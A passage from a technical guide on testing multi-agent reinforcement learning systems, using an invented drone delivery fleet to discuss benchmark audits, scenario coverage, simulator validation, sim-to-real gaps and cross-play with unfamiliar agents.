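Here a is the action, o is the current observation, h is the history, and U is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose a drone's current observation leaves it equally likely to climb or hold, which is one bit of uncertainty. If also knowing that a neighbour flew behind a tower three seconds ago cuts this to 0.25 bits, history relevance is 0.75.

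Three related measures concern coordination:

- Private information flow is how much one agent's history and observation help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history and observation already reveal.
- Action coupling is how strongly two agents' simultaneous actions are linked, beyond what their current observations explain. Two drones that always swerve to the right when they meet could show this.
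- Directed action information is how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the other's own past reveals.

Estimates of such quantities are rarely exactly zero, even when there is no real link. The team therefore shuffled each agent's actions within an episode to destroy any link, then recalculated the measures. They counted a property as present if the original value exceeded the average shuffled value for any agent under any of the training set-ups. This standard is lenient, so the counts may overstate coordination in the benchmarks.

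| Suite | What the agents do | Memory raises return | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPE | moving dots share out or find targets | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | fight battles in a fast reimplementation of SMAC | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 maps | fight randomly generated battles | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
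| MaBrax | move parts of one simulated robot | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | play a card game without seeing their own cards | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | cook in a fully visible kitchen | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | cook when some information is hidden | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

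Memory raised the return in only 43% of the 37 scenarios, although history relevance was above the shuffled level in all of them. Many policies therefore tracked the past without getting a higher return from it. MPE, the suite with the simplest graphics and physics, was the only one where every scenario passed all four tests.

The SMAX results seem to conflict with the finding by Ellis and colleagues that the time step alone was enough to win many of the original SMAC maps. SMAX is a different program, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Memory may also have helped by letting the network count time steps, so a gain from memory does not prove that agents were inferring hidden information.

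As Tessera and colleagues acknowledge, the audit measures the behaviour of policies trained with two common methods, not the tasks themselves. In Hanabi, where players have to infer their own cards from other players' hints, the audit found no gap. This shows that IPPO and MAPPO did not benefit from memory there, but a stronger method might. The team also trained without parameter sharing, which the invented fleet uses, so the figures may not apply to the fleet.

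### High scores from agents that observe nothing

An earlier paper by the same team, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), helps explain how agents can score well without this kind of reasoning. It starts from the Markov property, which means that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to predicting what happens next. To act well, an agent has to use its history to reconstruct the part of the state it can't see, and also predict what the other agents will do.

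In one game, four agents each choose an action and guess the others' actions at every step, and their shared reward is the accuracy of the guesses. The game seems to require agents to work out what the others will do. Agents with memory scored 9.97, but blind versions of the same agents, which received no observations, still scored 8.94. The agents had settled on predictable actions, so they could guess one another's actions without observing anything.

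When the team replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed a fixed cycle of actions, the scores fell to 4.80 with observations and 4.57 without. The team then trained new agents alongside such partners, whose cycles began at a random point in each episode. Agents with memory learned to predict their partners, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks could therefore learn to use their observations, but did so only when the task required it.

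The same weakness appears in an established benchmark. In some MaBrax tasks, blind agents without even a clock still achieved a meaningful return.

This also matters for later robustness tests, since sensor noise can't affect an agent that ignores its sensors. When the 2026 audit added noise to two MPE tasks, performance fell more in the task where agents relied more on their observations. A small drop under noise can therefore be a warning sign, unless the evaluator has already checked that the policy uses its observations.

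### Benchmarks closer to safety-critical use

Some benchmarks record physical limits or use real data, which makes them more relevant to safety than StarCraft. Their definitions of failure differ considerably.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Safe MARobosuite and Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym as benchmarks for multi-agent robot control. They add constraints such as limits on torque or collisions. The tasks can be narrower than the benchmark names suggest. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a robot-hand task from Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym in which the agents control different parts of the hands, and a violation occurs when one finger bends beyond a set range. This can be a good test of whether a training method respects a limit, but it is weak evidence about independent machines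 that might collide.

Electricity grid benchmarks are a closer match. Rooftop solar panels can push the local voltage too high, and heavy demand at night can pull it too low. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) provide three simulated networks based on real public data. Each network has between six and 38 solar inverters, which MARL agents learn to control so that the voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value. They chose this problem partly because failures are less severe than elsewhere in the grid, so success would not show that MARL is ready for more critical grid tasks.

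*Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) scores policies on this benchmark by the controllable ratio, the share of time steps in which every voltage is in the safe range. This ratio has the same weakness as the share of safe time in the drone example. It counts a voltage 6% too high the same as one 30% too high, and does not distinguish one long failure from many short ones.

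Other grid benchmarks test how agents route power through transmission lines. In *RL2Grid* (2025), an episode covers a month in five-minute steps, with disruptions such as scheduled maintenance. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) adds unplanned outages on two small networks. A simulated opponent disconnects a line at random, restores it after a set time, and waits before the next attack. This is harder than a grid with no faults, but it doesn't test how agents respond when a storm brings down several lines at once.

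Li and colleagues test traffic signals in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and also test quadrotor swarms, which resemble the invented fleet more than any grid does. They test both under 13 kinds of disturbance but do not report a separate count of collisions.

Rail and air traffic have fewer shared tests of this kind. In Flatland, a rail simulator created with Swiss Federal Railways, trains run on a generated network and some stop at random to imitate breakdowns. Only one train can occupy a section of track at a time, so mistakes cause delays and deadlocks but never collisions. The air-taxi simulations of Choi and colleagues count aircraft that come too close to each other, but the team built them for its own study.

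For driving, the survey of safe reinforcement learning lists SMARTS as a benchmark for several learning agents and Highway-env as a benchmark for a single agent. CARLA, which Sisask and colleagues used to test their self-play policies, records traffic violations as well as crashes.

| Benchmark or test | Safety events recorded | Source of the data | Fleet size | Faults | Unfamiliar agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
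| Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, hand task | finger beyond its permitted range | physics simulation | parts of robot hands | none described | none described |
| Voltage control (Wang and colleagues, 2021) | voltage more than 5% from nominal | real public grid data | 6–38 inverters | measurement error | none described |
| Power routing (*RL2Grid* and *Centrally Coordinated…*) | overloaded or disconnected lines | simulated grids | small to large networks | maintenance, random outages | opponent that cuts lines |
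| Traffic signals (Li and colleagues) | none reported separately from return | real traffic data | several signals | 13 disturbances | agents whose actions the test disturbs |
| Quadrotors (Li and colleagues) | none reported separately from return | models of real robots | several drones | 13 disturbances | agents whose actions the test disturbs |
| Air taxis (Choi and colleagues) | aircraft closer than 1,500 feet | simulated routes | 8 or 16 aircraft | none described | none described |
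| Rail (Flatland) | none; collisions are impossible | generated track | a few to hundreds of trains | random breakdowns | none |
| Driving (CARLA) | collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations | simulated towns | usually one car under test | depends on the test | scripted traffic |

The drone company needs near misses, realistic traffic, ten drones, a failed radio and other operators' aircraft in the same test, and no benchmark in the table has all five. It can use these benchmarks to choose between training methods, but it will have to build its own scenarios to test the claim.

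### Fixed tasks or generated tasks

A benchmark can use a fixed list of tasks, as SMAC does, or generate new ones from a set of rules, as SMACv2 does. Researchers disagree about which is better.

The argument for generated tasks is that agents can memorise a fixed one. Gorsane and colleagues note that researchers commonly train and test on the same map, and that many MARL methods fail after small changes to their environment. They recommend focusing more on benchmarks that test generalisation, for instance by drawing separate tasks for training and testing. Driving researchers similarly hold back recorded scenes for testing.

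The argument for fixed tasks is that they make comparisons more precise, since a method that happens to draw easier tasks than another will look better than it is. Gorsane and colleagues accept this argument and still see a role for fixed sets in research that takes small, careful steps. They want the benchmark's designers to choose the set and specify its settings, so that researchers can't pick favourable maps.

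Comparing policies on different scenarios can be much less precise than comparing them on the same ones. Suppose two equally good drone policies each succeed in 95% of light-traffic scenarios and 15% of heavy-traffic scenarios, and the generator produces both kinds equally often. If the evaluator tests each policy on its own random set of 20 scenarios, the gap between their success rates has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Testing both on the same random set of 20 reduces the standard deviation to about 9 points.

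An evaluator can therefore get much of the benefit of both approaches by generating a list of scenarios once, keeping it out of training, and running every policy on it. The list will eventually need replacing, because developers who keep choosing the policy that scores best on it will gradually fit their work to those scenarios.

Generated tasks also test only the variation that their designers included. If the drone simulator draws wind speeds of up to 6 metres per second, a million new scenarios will provide no evidence about the 10-metre-per-second winds in the company's claim.

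### Checks to run before trusting a benchmark

Four fairly cheap experiments can show whether a benchmark is worth using.

The evaluator trains one set of blind agents that receive only their identity number and the time step, and another set that receives no input at all. If either does nearly as well as normal agents, the benchmark does not test whether agents respond to their surroundings. Blanking out the inputs of an already trained policy is not enough, because a policy that has learned to use them will probably fail without them even if the task does not require them. If a blind drone fleet scores well, the evaluator should vary the traffic and departure times and train it again.

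To check whether a benchmark tests memory, the evaluator trains policies with and without memory on the same seeds and compares them in pairs, as in the 2026 audit. If there is no gap, either the task does not need memory or the training method failed to teach the policy to use it. To find out which, the evaluator can give the memoryless policy the missing information directly, such as the last known position of a drone whose radio has failed. If its score rises, the information matters and the training method is the problem.

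**A simple rule-based controller** could be as basic as "fly straight, and climb if another aircraft is within 50 metres". If it has no near misses either, the scenarios are too easy to show that learning adds anything. Some grid competitions build a similar comparison into the score. In the one *HUGO* (2024) uses, an agent that does nothing scores 0, and a worse one can score as low as −100. For voltage control, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe two conventional methods that can serve as reference points. Droop control is a simple local rule. Optimal power flow calculates the best settings from complete information about the grid, so it shows roughly how much room for improvement there is.

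The evaluator checks whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that an established method already scores close to the maximum. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ordinary QMIX won 98.8% of battles on a simplified version of SMAC's 3m map, which left no room to show a significant improvement. A policy with that win rate has a 68% chance of a perfect score over 32 test episodes, the most common number in the papers that Gorsane and colleagues examined. Such a map can still show that a change hurts performance. In the same study, one modification lowered the average win rate to 96.4% and made the results much more variable.

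Saturation is a particular problem for safety measures, because the number of near misses can't fall below zero. If two drone policies both have no near misses, the evaluator can add radio failures, wind or more aircraft, within the operating domain, until at least one policy fails. If neither fails at the limits of the domain, the evaluator needs many more hours of testing to tell them apart.

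## Building test scenarios and checking the simulator

No existing benchmark covers the drone company's claim, so the company has to write its own test scenarios. Each scenario specifies a starting state, the surroundings, the other agents and any disturbances. Nearly all the scenarios will run in a simulator, so the evaluator also has to check that the simulator behaves enough like the real sector.

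### From the operating domain to a list of scenarios

Because nobody can list every situation a vehicle might meet, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the system's stated operating domain. To do this, the evaluator breaks the domain into factors, which are conditions that vary from hour to hour and could affect safety. For the invented fleet, these include wind, other aircraft, radio faults and the number of drones in the air.

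Each factor needs a range, and the claim supplies most of them, such as wind up to 10 metres per second. The claim doesn't cover rain, so the company must either test in rain or ground the fleet when it rains.

Next, the evaluator estimates from weather records and traffic logs how often each condition occurs. Suppose strong wind and a failed radio coincide in 0.5% of operating hours. In those hours the fleet has 40 near misses per 1,000 hours, and in all others it has 0.2. The overall rate is

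0.005 × 40 + 0.995 × 0.2 ≈ 0.4 near misses per 1,000 hours

Half of the risk comes from one hour in 200. If the evaluator draws 1,000 test hours in their natural proportions, only about five will have this combination, and probably none of them will contain a near miss. If the evaluator makes half of the test hours severe and takes a plain average, the fleet will seem to have 20 near misses per 1,000 hours. The evaluator can avoid both problems by running many severe hours but giving them a weight of only 0.5% in the overall rate.

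The fleet in this example meets its claim of less than one near miss per 1,000 hours, but its near-miss rate is 40 times that limit when a radio fails in strong wind. The company should narrow the operating domain and land the drones in those conditions.

Engineers can suggest other rare, severe combinations from experience and incident reports, and search algorithms can find more. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links each scenario to a part of the operating domain and to the malfunctions it tests, so an auditor can see which hazards have no test.

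### Covering every pair of conditions

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, instead requires every pair of factor values to appear together in at least one scenario, or every triple in a stricter version. *SeqTG* (2026) cites evidence that interactions between settings trigger a large share of software failures in the field, and describes the pairwise version as particularly popular in industry. It is less clear whether learned policies fail in the same way.

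Take four factors for the drone fleet, each with three values. They have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. There are six ways to choose two factors and nine pairs of values for each choice, which makes 54 pairs. One scenario covers six of them, so the list needs at least nine scenarios, and nine are enough:

| Scenario | Wind (m/s) | Other aircraft per hour | Radios | Drones in the air |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
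| 1 | 0 | 0 | all work | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | one out from take-off | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | one fails in flight | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | one out from take-off | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | one fails in flight | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | all work | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | one fails in flight | 6 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | all work | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 | one out from take-off | 2 |

Every pair of settings appears exactly once, but no scenario combines the strongest wind, the most traffic, a failed radio and ten drones. That is probably the most dangerous hour the claim covers, so the evaluator has to add it by hand. The nine scenarios also cover only 36 of the 108 triples, and covering them all takes at least 27 scenarios.

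The reduction grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 scenarios can cover all 405 pairs of values. Finding the shortest list is computationally hard when some combinations are forbidden, so evaluators generally accept a reasonably short one from a tool such as ACTS or PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

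Each row describes a type of hour, which the evaluator should run many times. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a common next step, in which software picks exact values within each row's intervals, often by sampling from their real-world distributions. Scenario 8 might then run 200 times with different gusts, parcels and arrival times.

### Why fleet size is a factor of its own

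Ten drones form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If each pair has a near miss once every 45,000 hours, whatever the other drones are doing, ten drones have one near miss per 1,000 hours. Twenty drones in the same sector have one per 237 hours, so doubling the fleet more than quadruples the rate.

This estimate may still be too low, because it ignores the three-drone encounters described earlier. The number of possible groups of three rises from 120 with ten drones to 1,140 with twenty. A test with ten drones is therefore weak evidence about a fleet of twenty, and the evaluator should test every fleet size that the operator might fly.

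A larger fleet also widens the gap between per-drone and whole-run success rates. *LEARN* (2025) reports both rates for eight quadrotors. If each drone independently succeeded 99% of the time, every drone would succeed in 92% of runs with a fleet of eight and in 82% of runs with a fleet of twenty.

### When many scenarios are near copies

A generator can produce 10,000 scenarios that test almost the same thing. If two drones pass 300 metres apart, raising the wind from 3.1 to 3.2 metres per second creates a new scenario but adds very little evidence. Evaluators can measure diversity by the conditions the tests include, by how the aircraft move, or by the failures that result.

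Parameter coverage is the share of possible conditions that the tests include. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for driving simulators, calculates it for each dimension d as

Cov_d = categories of d that appear in the tests / categories of d that are possible

It then takes a weighted average of these figures and a similar figure for pairs of categories. Its dimensions include the type of interaction, level of risk, kind of failure and operating conditions. This is useful because a list of scenarios can include every wind speed without ever bringing two drones close together. But coverage depends on how finely the evaluator divides each dimension, so 100% is easy to reach with only three categories of wind.

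Trajectory distance compares the paths that the aircraft fly. For two scenarios A and B with the same number of drones, one version is

D(A, B) = average over drones and seconds of the distance between a drone's position in A and its partner's position in B

The evaluator pairs the drones in whichever way gives the smallest D, since identical drones are interchangeable. If many scenarios have a neighbour only a few metres away by this measure, the list contains many near copies. But D can be large because of something irrelevant to safety, such as a parcel going to the other side of the sector, and a difference of only five metres can separate a collision from a miss. For safety tests, it makes more sense to compare only the relative positions of the drones involved, over the 30 seconds before their closest approach.

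The evaluator can also count distinct types of failure. If 190 of 200 near misses are head-on meetings at the same tower, the tests have found one problem 190 times. The survey of generative methods describes software that groups similar hazardous scenarios and keeps the centre of each group as a test. This removes duplicates but can discard the most extreme scenario in a group. The count also depends on the policy, because a policy that never fails gives a count of zero however varied the tests are.

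Recorded traffic is repetitive. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, searched about 129,000 scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Of the some 4.2 million road users in those scenes, 0.73% made a U-turn and 1.13% drove in reverse, mostly to leave a parking space.

### Holding out whole kinds of scenario

Testing on new random seeds shows whether a policy has memorised its training scenarios, but not what it does in a kind of situation its designers never thought of. To estimate that, the evaluator leaves a whole kind of situation out of training, such as radio failures in flight or one neighbourhood of the sector, and then tests the policy on it. The company will want its deployed policy to train on every known hazard, so it can run this check on a second policy trained by the same method. The result then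 describes the training method and is only indirect evidence about the deployed policy.

Cornelisse and colleagues did both kinds of test on a policy they trained by self-play to drive every controlled car in a scene. Each car had to reach the place where the recorded human driver ended up about nine seconds later. On 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The results on the training scenes were almost the same, so the policy had not simply memorised those scenes.

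These percentages are averages over the cars in each scene, and at least one car failed in 896 of the 10,000 scenes. The averages include many cars that started right next to their goals. Excluding those cars lowers the success rate to 99.40% and raises collisions to 0.5% and off-road events to 0.6%. Cornelisse and colleagues put the crash rate at about one every 30 minutes, far higher than the rate for human drivers.

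They then edited 13 of the test scenes, with 27 cars in total, to put the goals behind the cars. The success rate dropped from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% of cars collided. After 15 minutes of further training on those 13 scenes, the policy reached every goal in them. This shows that the weakness is easy to fix once found, but a new set of edited scenes is needed to show that the policy has learned to turn around in general.

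*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer self-play policy on two sets of scenes built from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving in four cities. The first set, val14, contains 14 common types of scenario, and the policy scored 94.19 out of 100, the best of the planners compared. The second, InterPlan, contains rare situations such as construction zones, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians. The policy scored 70.87 there, again the best result. Most of the drop came from slow progress, but the policy was also less safe. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.0 on val14 to 95.5 on a larger version of InterPlan.

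This policy's training included artificial construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, so InterPlan does not test it on new kinds of hazards. Wu and colleagues credit that training for the high score. A policy trained without such hazards might do much worse.

They did test on a kind of road left out of training, though, and the result was encouraging. A policy trained only on maps of US cities drove in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It scored 0.747 for realistic driving, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. The US-trained policy had apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes.

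Planners with similarly high scores on common scenes can perform very differently on other scenes. SPDM, a rule-based planner, scores 92.28 on val14 with 15 candidate paths at each step and 91.60 with 60. On InterPlan, the same two versions score 42.00 and 63.66.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue that a planner can largely solve val14 by following its lane and checking for collisions. They picked 1,000 Waymo scenes at random and another 1,000 for their difficulty, judged by factors such as how many other paths cross the car's own and how often a collision is less than three seconds away. A rule-based planner beat a self-play policy by 64 points to 58 on the random scenes but lost by 45 to 24 on the difficult ones. A drone company could select difficult scenarios in a similar way, using crossing flight paths and the time to closest approach.

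| Test set | What it contains | Result | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo scenes (Cornelisse and colleagues) | 10,000 new scenes of nine seconds | 99.8% of cars reached their goals | pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights, longer trips, drivers with other policies |
| Edited Waymo scenes (Cornelisse and colleagues) | 13 scenes with goals behind the cars | 53.5% reached their goals | the same, and every other unusual manoeuvre |
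| val14 (Wu and colleagues) | 14 common scenario types | 94.19 out of 100 | rare hazards, errors in perception, varied driving styles |
| InterPlan (Wu and colleagues) | 80 scenes with rare hazards | 70.87 out of 100 | hazards of a kind absent from training, errors in perception, varied driving styles |

In all four tests, the simulator gave the policy the exact positions of nearby cars. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) instead gave a self-play policy camera images and tested it in a photorealistic simulator. The policy completed an average of 79% of the route in easy scenes and 33% in hard ones. Its overall average of 50% was the best of the methods compared. The scenes differ from those in the four earlier tests, so the gap in results isn't all due to perception, but a test that supplies exact positions can't measure the risk from perception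 errors.

### Comparing the simulator with recordings

To validate a simulator, the evaluator records real operations and checks whether simulated ones have similar distributions of speed, spacing, climb rate and radio delay. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge does this for traffic. Software simulates 32 possible eight-second continuations of a recorded scene, and the score reflects how probable the real outcome is among them. In the 2023 edition, recorded human driving scores 0.722 and the agents that Wu and colleagues trained score 0.632.

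A good average score can hide errors in the events that matter for safety. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that cars in the top two entries in the 2024 challenge collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%. The human drivers in the recordings rarely or never did either. The drone evaluator should therefore compare how often aircraft pass within 50 metres of each other, as well as their average spacing.

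Another easy check is to score the recorded human drivers. When Wu and colleagues did this, the off-road measure flagged human drivers in two cities several times as often as elsewhere. They attribute this to errors in the road edges of the converted maps. Without this check, an evaluator could mistake a fault in the map for a fault in the policy.

The simulator also has to move the other traffic, either by replaying recorded paths, which can't respond to the tested vehicle, or by simulating traffic that reacts to it. Mixing replayed and reactive vehicles can produce strange results. On val14, a car that replays the human driver's path among reactive traffic scores only 82.05, and many of the lost points are for at-fault collisions, presumably because the simulated traffic departs from the recording and the replayed car can't brake for it.

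The choice between replayed and reactive traffic can also change which planner scores higher. On the difficult scenes that Distelzweig and colleagues selected, the self-play policy scored 45 and a model trained to imitate recorded drivers scored 28 when the traffic followed simple reactive rules. With replayed traffic, the imitation model scored slightly higher, 38 to 37, probably because the replayed cars move as if the recorded driver were still driving the planner's car. In the drone example, replay is good enough for an airliner that would never change course to avoid a drone. Encounters with other delivery drones need reactive traffic, but the evaluator has to compare the model of that traffic with recordings because it is also a guess.

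### Physics and delay

A basic test of simulated physics is to give the simulator a recorded state and action and measure the error in its predicted next state. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this at each step of a real flight. Small errors can add up, so the evaluator should also compare whole simulated flights with real ones.

How closely a simulator appears to match reality also depends on what is measured. *ASTER* (2026) flew a single drone with a hanging load around the same tracks in simulation and reality. Its top speeds matched to within 6%, but one loop took 37% longer in reality (1.34 seconds) than in simulation (0.98 seconds). An error like this may not matter for one drone, but it can cause a collision if two drones plan to cross the same point one after the other.

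Delay causes another problem when several agents act at once. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) notes that simulated robots act in step with one another, while real ones act after varying delays. The same actions from the same starting state can therefore lead to different results. The team built a second simulator without this synchronisation and tested its policies there before using real robots. In the drone fleet, if a radio report from a neighbour flying at 15 metres per second is half a second old, the reported position is off by 7.5 metres, which is half the horizontal near-miss distance.

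In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) compared several sources of error in traffic signal control. They trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in a second, changing what the controller observes, how its actions take effect, how traffic moves, or what the controller is rewarded for. Across ten road networks, delayed actions increased travel times the most, and the increases tended to be larger on more congested networks. Training with a delay helped much less than teaching the controller to predict the traffic at the moment its action would take effect.

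Both environments were simulations, so the study measures sensitivity to errors the team chose, and the team tested those errors one at a time. The drone evaluator can use the same approach to find which parts of the simulator need the most careful measurement. For example, if an extra half second of radio delay doubles the near misses and a 10% error in air resistance changes nothing, the company should spend its time measuring radio delay.

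### Policies that exploit simulator errors

Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the drone simulator checks for collisions once a second. If two drones meet head-on, each flying at 15 metres per second, they move 30 metres relative to each other between checks. If they touch whenever their centres are within one metre, they are in contact for only two of those 30 metres, so the simulator misses 14 out of 15 such collisions. A policy could learn to fly fast and straight at other drones because it is rarely penalised for hitting them.

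Checking positions every hundredth of a second will reveal this error, because the number of collisions will jump. More test hours in the same simulator won't reveal it. Running the frozen policy in a second simulator, preferably one that a different team wrote, can expose other errors of this kind.

A simulator can also leave out part of the system under test. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) trained robots in a simulation where collisions were an acceptable part of some missions. The real robots had a built-in protection layer that prevented collisions, so they slowed down, turned away or stopped farther apart than in simulation. This worsened performance on some missions and improved it on another. The drone company should run its collision-avoidance filter in the simulator, with the same software version and settings as in flight.

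### From simulation to hardware

The model-car study by Beerwerth and colleagues directly tested the same multi-agent policies in simulation and on hardware. Collisions doubled between the detailed simulation and the track, partly because of a few bad runs. The average over the middle half of the runs rose less, from 1.47 to 2.45 collisions per 100 metres.

Other measures barely changed. Average speed fell by 6%, and the distance driven outside the lane rose from 39 to 41 metres per 100. An evaluator who validated the simulator only on speed and lane-keeping would have judged it accurate and underestimated collisions by half. The team had already fitted its vehicle model to real driving logs and included imperfect sensors and controls, so these steps don't guarantee a realistic collision rate. The gap could be larger or smaller for full-size vehicles. *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and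 Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (2025) lists localisation, perception, actuation and uncertainty modelling as areas where results from small vehicles may not carry over.

Transfer from simulation to real hardware sometimes goes well. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), five drones using a policy trained in simulation flew indoors and among trees outdoors without any collisions. This is good evidence that such a policy can work outside a simulator, but a short series of flights can't establish a rate as low as one near miss per 1,000 hours.

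Research on single robots gives a better idea of how far simulated success rates can be off:

| Study | Robot and task | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *R2S-EGO* | humanoid approaching chairs, first training scene | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| *R2S-EGO* | same task, improved training scene | 97.6% | 82.5% |
| *SimFoundry* | stacking dishes, first policy | 34% | 100% |
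| *SimFoundry* | stacking dishes, second policy | 64% | 100% |
| *SimFoundry* | stacking dishes, third policy | 0% | 40% |

In *R2S-EGO* (2026), a difference of 10 percentage points in simulation grew to more than 70 in reality. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the simulator greatly underestimated real success rates, yet simulated and real rates correlated at 0.88. A high correlation suggests that a simulator can rank policies, which is often enough to choose between them. The drone company's claim is about a rate, so its simulator also has to predict the absolute numbers accurately.

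The most informative check is to run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and compare each pair of results. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) did this with a robot arm. The simulated and real outcomes, success or failure, matched in 56–91% of paired trials, depending on the policy. Of the mismatched pairs, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality, so the simulator was clearly too optimistic. The evaluator should also compare the types of failure, because policies with equal success rates can fail in different ways, some of them critical (*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2025).

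Pairing is harder for near misses, because flying real drones at each other risks a collision. The interception study avoided this risk by having a real drone chase a simulated one. The drone company could similarly fly one real drone among nine simulated neighbours to test its physics, delays and filter in close encounters. The company would still need to fly several real drones at safe distances to measure radio interference and the turbulence each drone leaves behind.

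## Testing with agents the system was not trained with

In most of the tests described so far, the drones meet either copies of themselves or traffic that the simulator's designers chose. In service, they will share the sector with piloted helicopters, other companies' drones and, during a software update, drones still running the company's previous policy. The evaluator therefore also has to test the fleet with unfamiliar agents, human or artificial, that were not present in the policy's training.

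### How agents settle on a convention

In the head-on encounters described earlier, chance decides whether the drones learn to swerve right or left. Suppose that early in training the shared policy swerves right 52% of the time. A drone that swerves right then passes safely in 52% of encounters, and one that swerves left in 48%. Training shifts the policy towards the better action, which makes swerving right better still, until the drones always do it. If another seed had started the policy at 48%, the same process would have ended with every drone swerving left. Both policies earn the same return, so evaluators can't tell from the training results which convention the drones have learned.

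*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of the card game Hanabi. The runs produced different conventions, and players from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate.

Self-play can even steer agents away from the one choice that would let them coordinate with unfamiliar partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pick one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both picked the tenth lever, which is the only one they can single out without prior agreement.

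Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, looks for choices like the odd lever. It maximises

average over relabellings φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

where J is the expected return, π¹ and π² are the two agents' policies, and φ relabels one agent's view of the world in a way that leaves the rules unchanged. For the drones, φ could swap left and right. A drone that always swerves right would then meet a partner that swerves left half the time, so training would favour a manoeuvre that works on either side, such as the higher drone climbing and the lower one descending. This only helps with symmetries that the designers know about. The evaluator needs another way to find conventions that nobody has noticed.

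### Filling in a cross-play matrix

Cross-play can reveal such conventions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the standard calculation. The evaluator trains S policies with different seeds and measures J(i, j), the average return when policy i plays the first role and policy j the second. The results fill an S × S matrix:

average self-play = sum of the S diagonal cells / S

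average cross-play = sum of the other cells / S(S − 1)

A large gap between the two averages means that the agents depend on conventions from their own run. Here is an invented matrix for three drone policies, with the share of head-on encounters that end without a near miss in place of return:

| | Westbound drone from run A | Westbound drone from run B | Westbound drone from run C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
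| Eastbound drone from run A | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Eastbound drone from run B | 8% | 98% | 10% |
| Eastbound drone from run C | 94% | 14% | 97% |

The diagonal averages 98% and the other six cells average 39%, but no pairing scores close to 39%. Runs A and C both swerve right and pass each other safely about 95% of the time. Run B swerves left and has a near miss with the others in about 90% of encounters. The evaluator should look at the individual cells because the cross-play average mostly reflects how many runs happened to settle on each side.

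Three runs are also too few. If each run is equally likely to settle on either side, the chance that all three agree is 1 in 4, in which case the matrix would show no problem. With eight runs, the chance falls to 1 in 128.

Testing more pairs doesn't make up for having few runs. Eight runs form 28 pairs, but three weak runs would affect 18 of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Wolski and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty from pairings in which each run appears only once.

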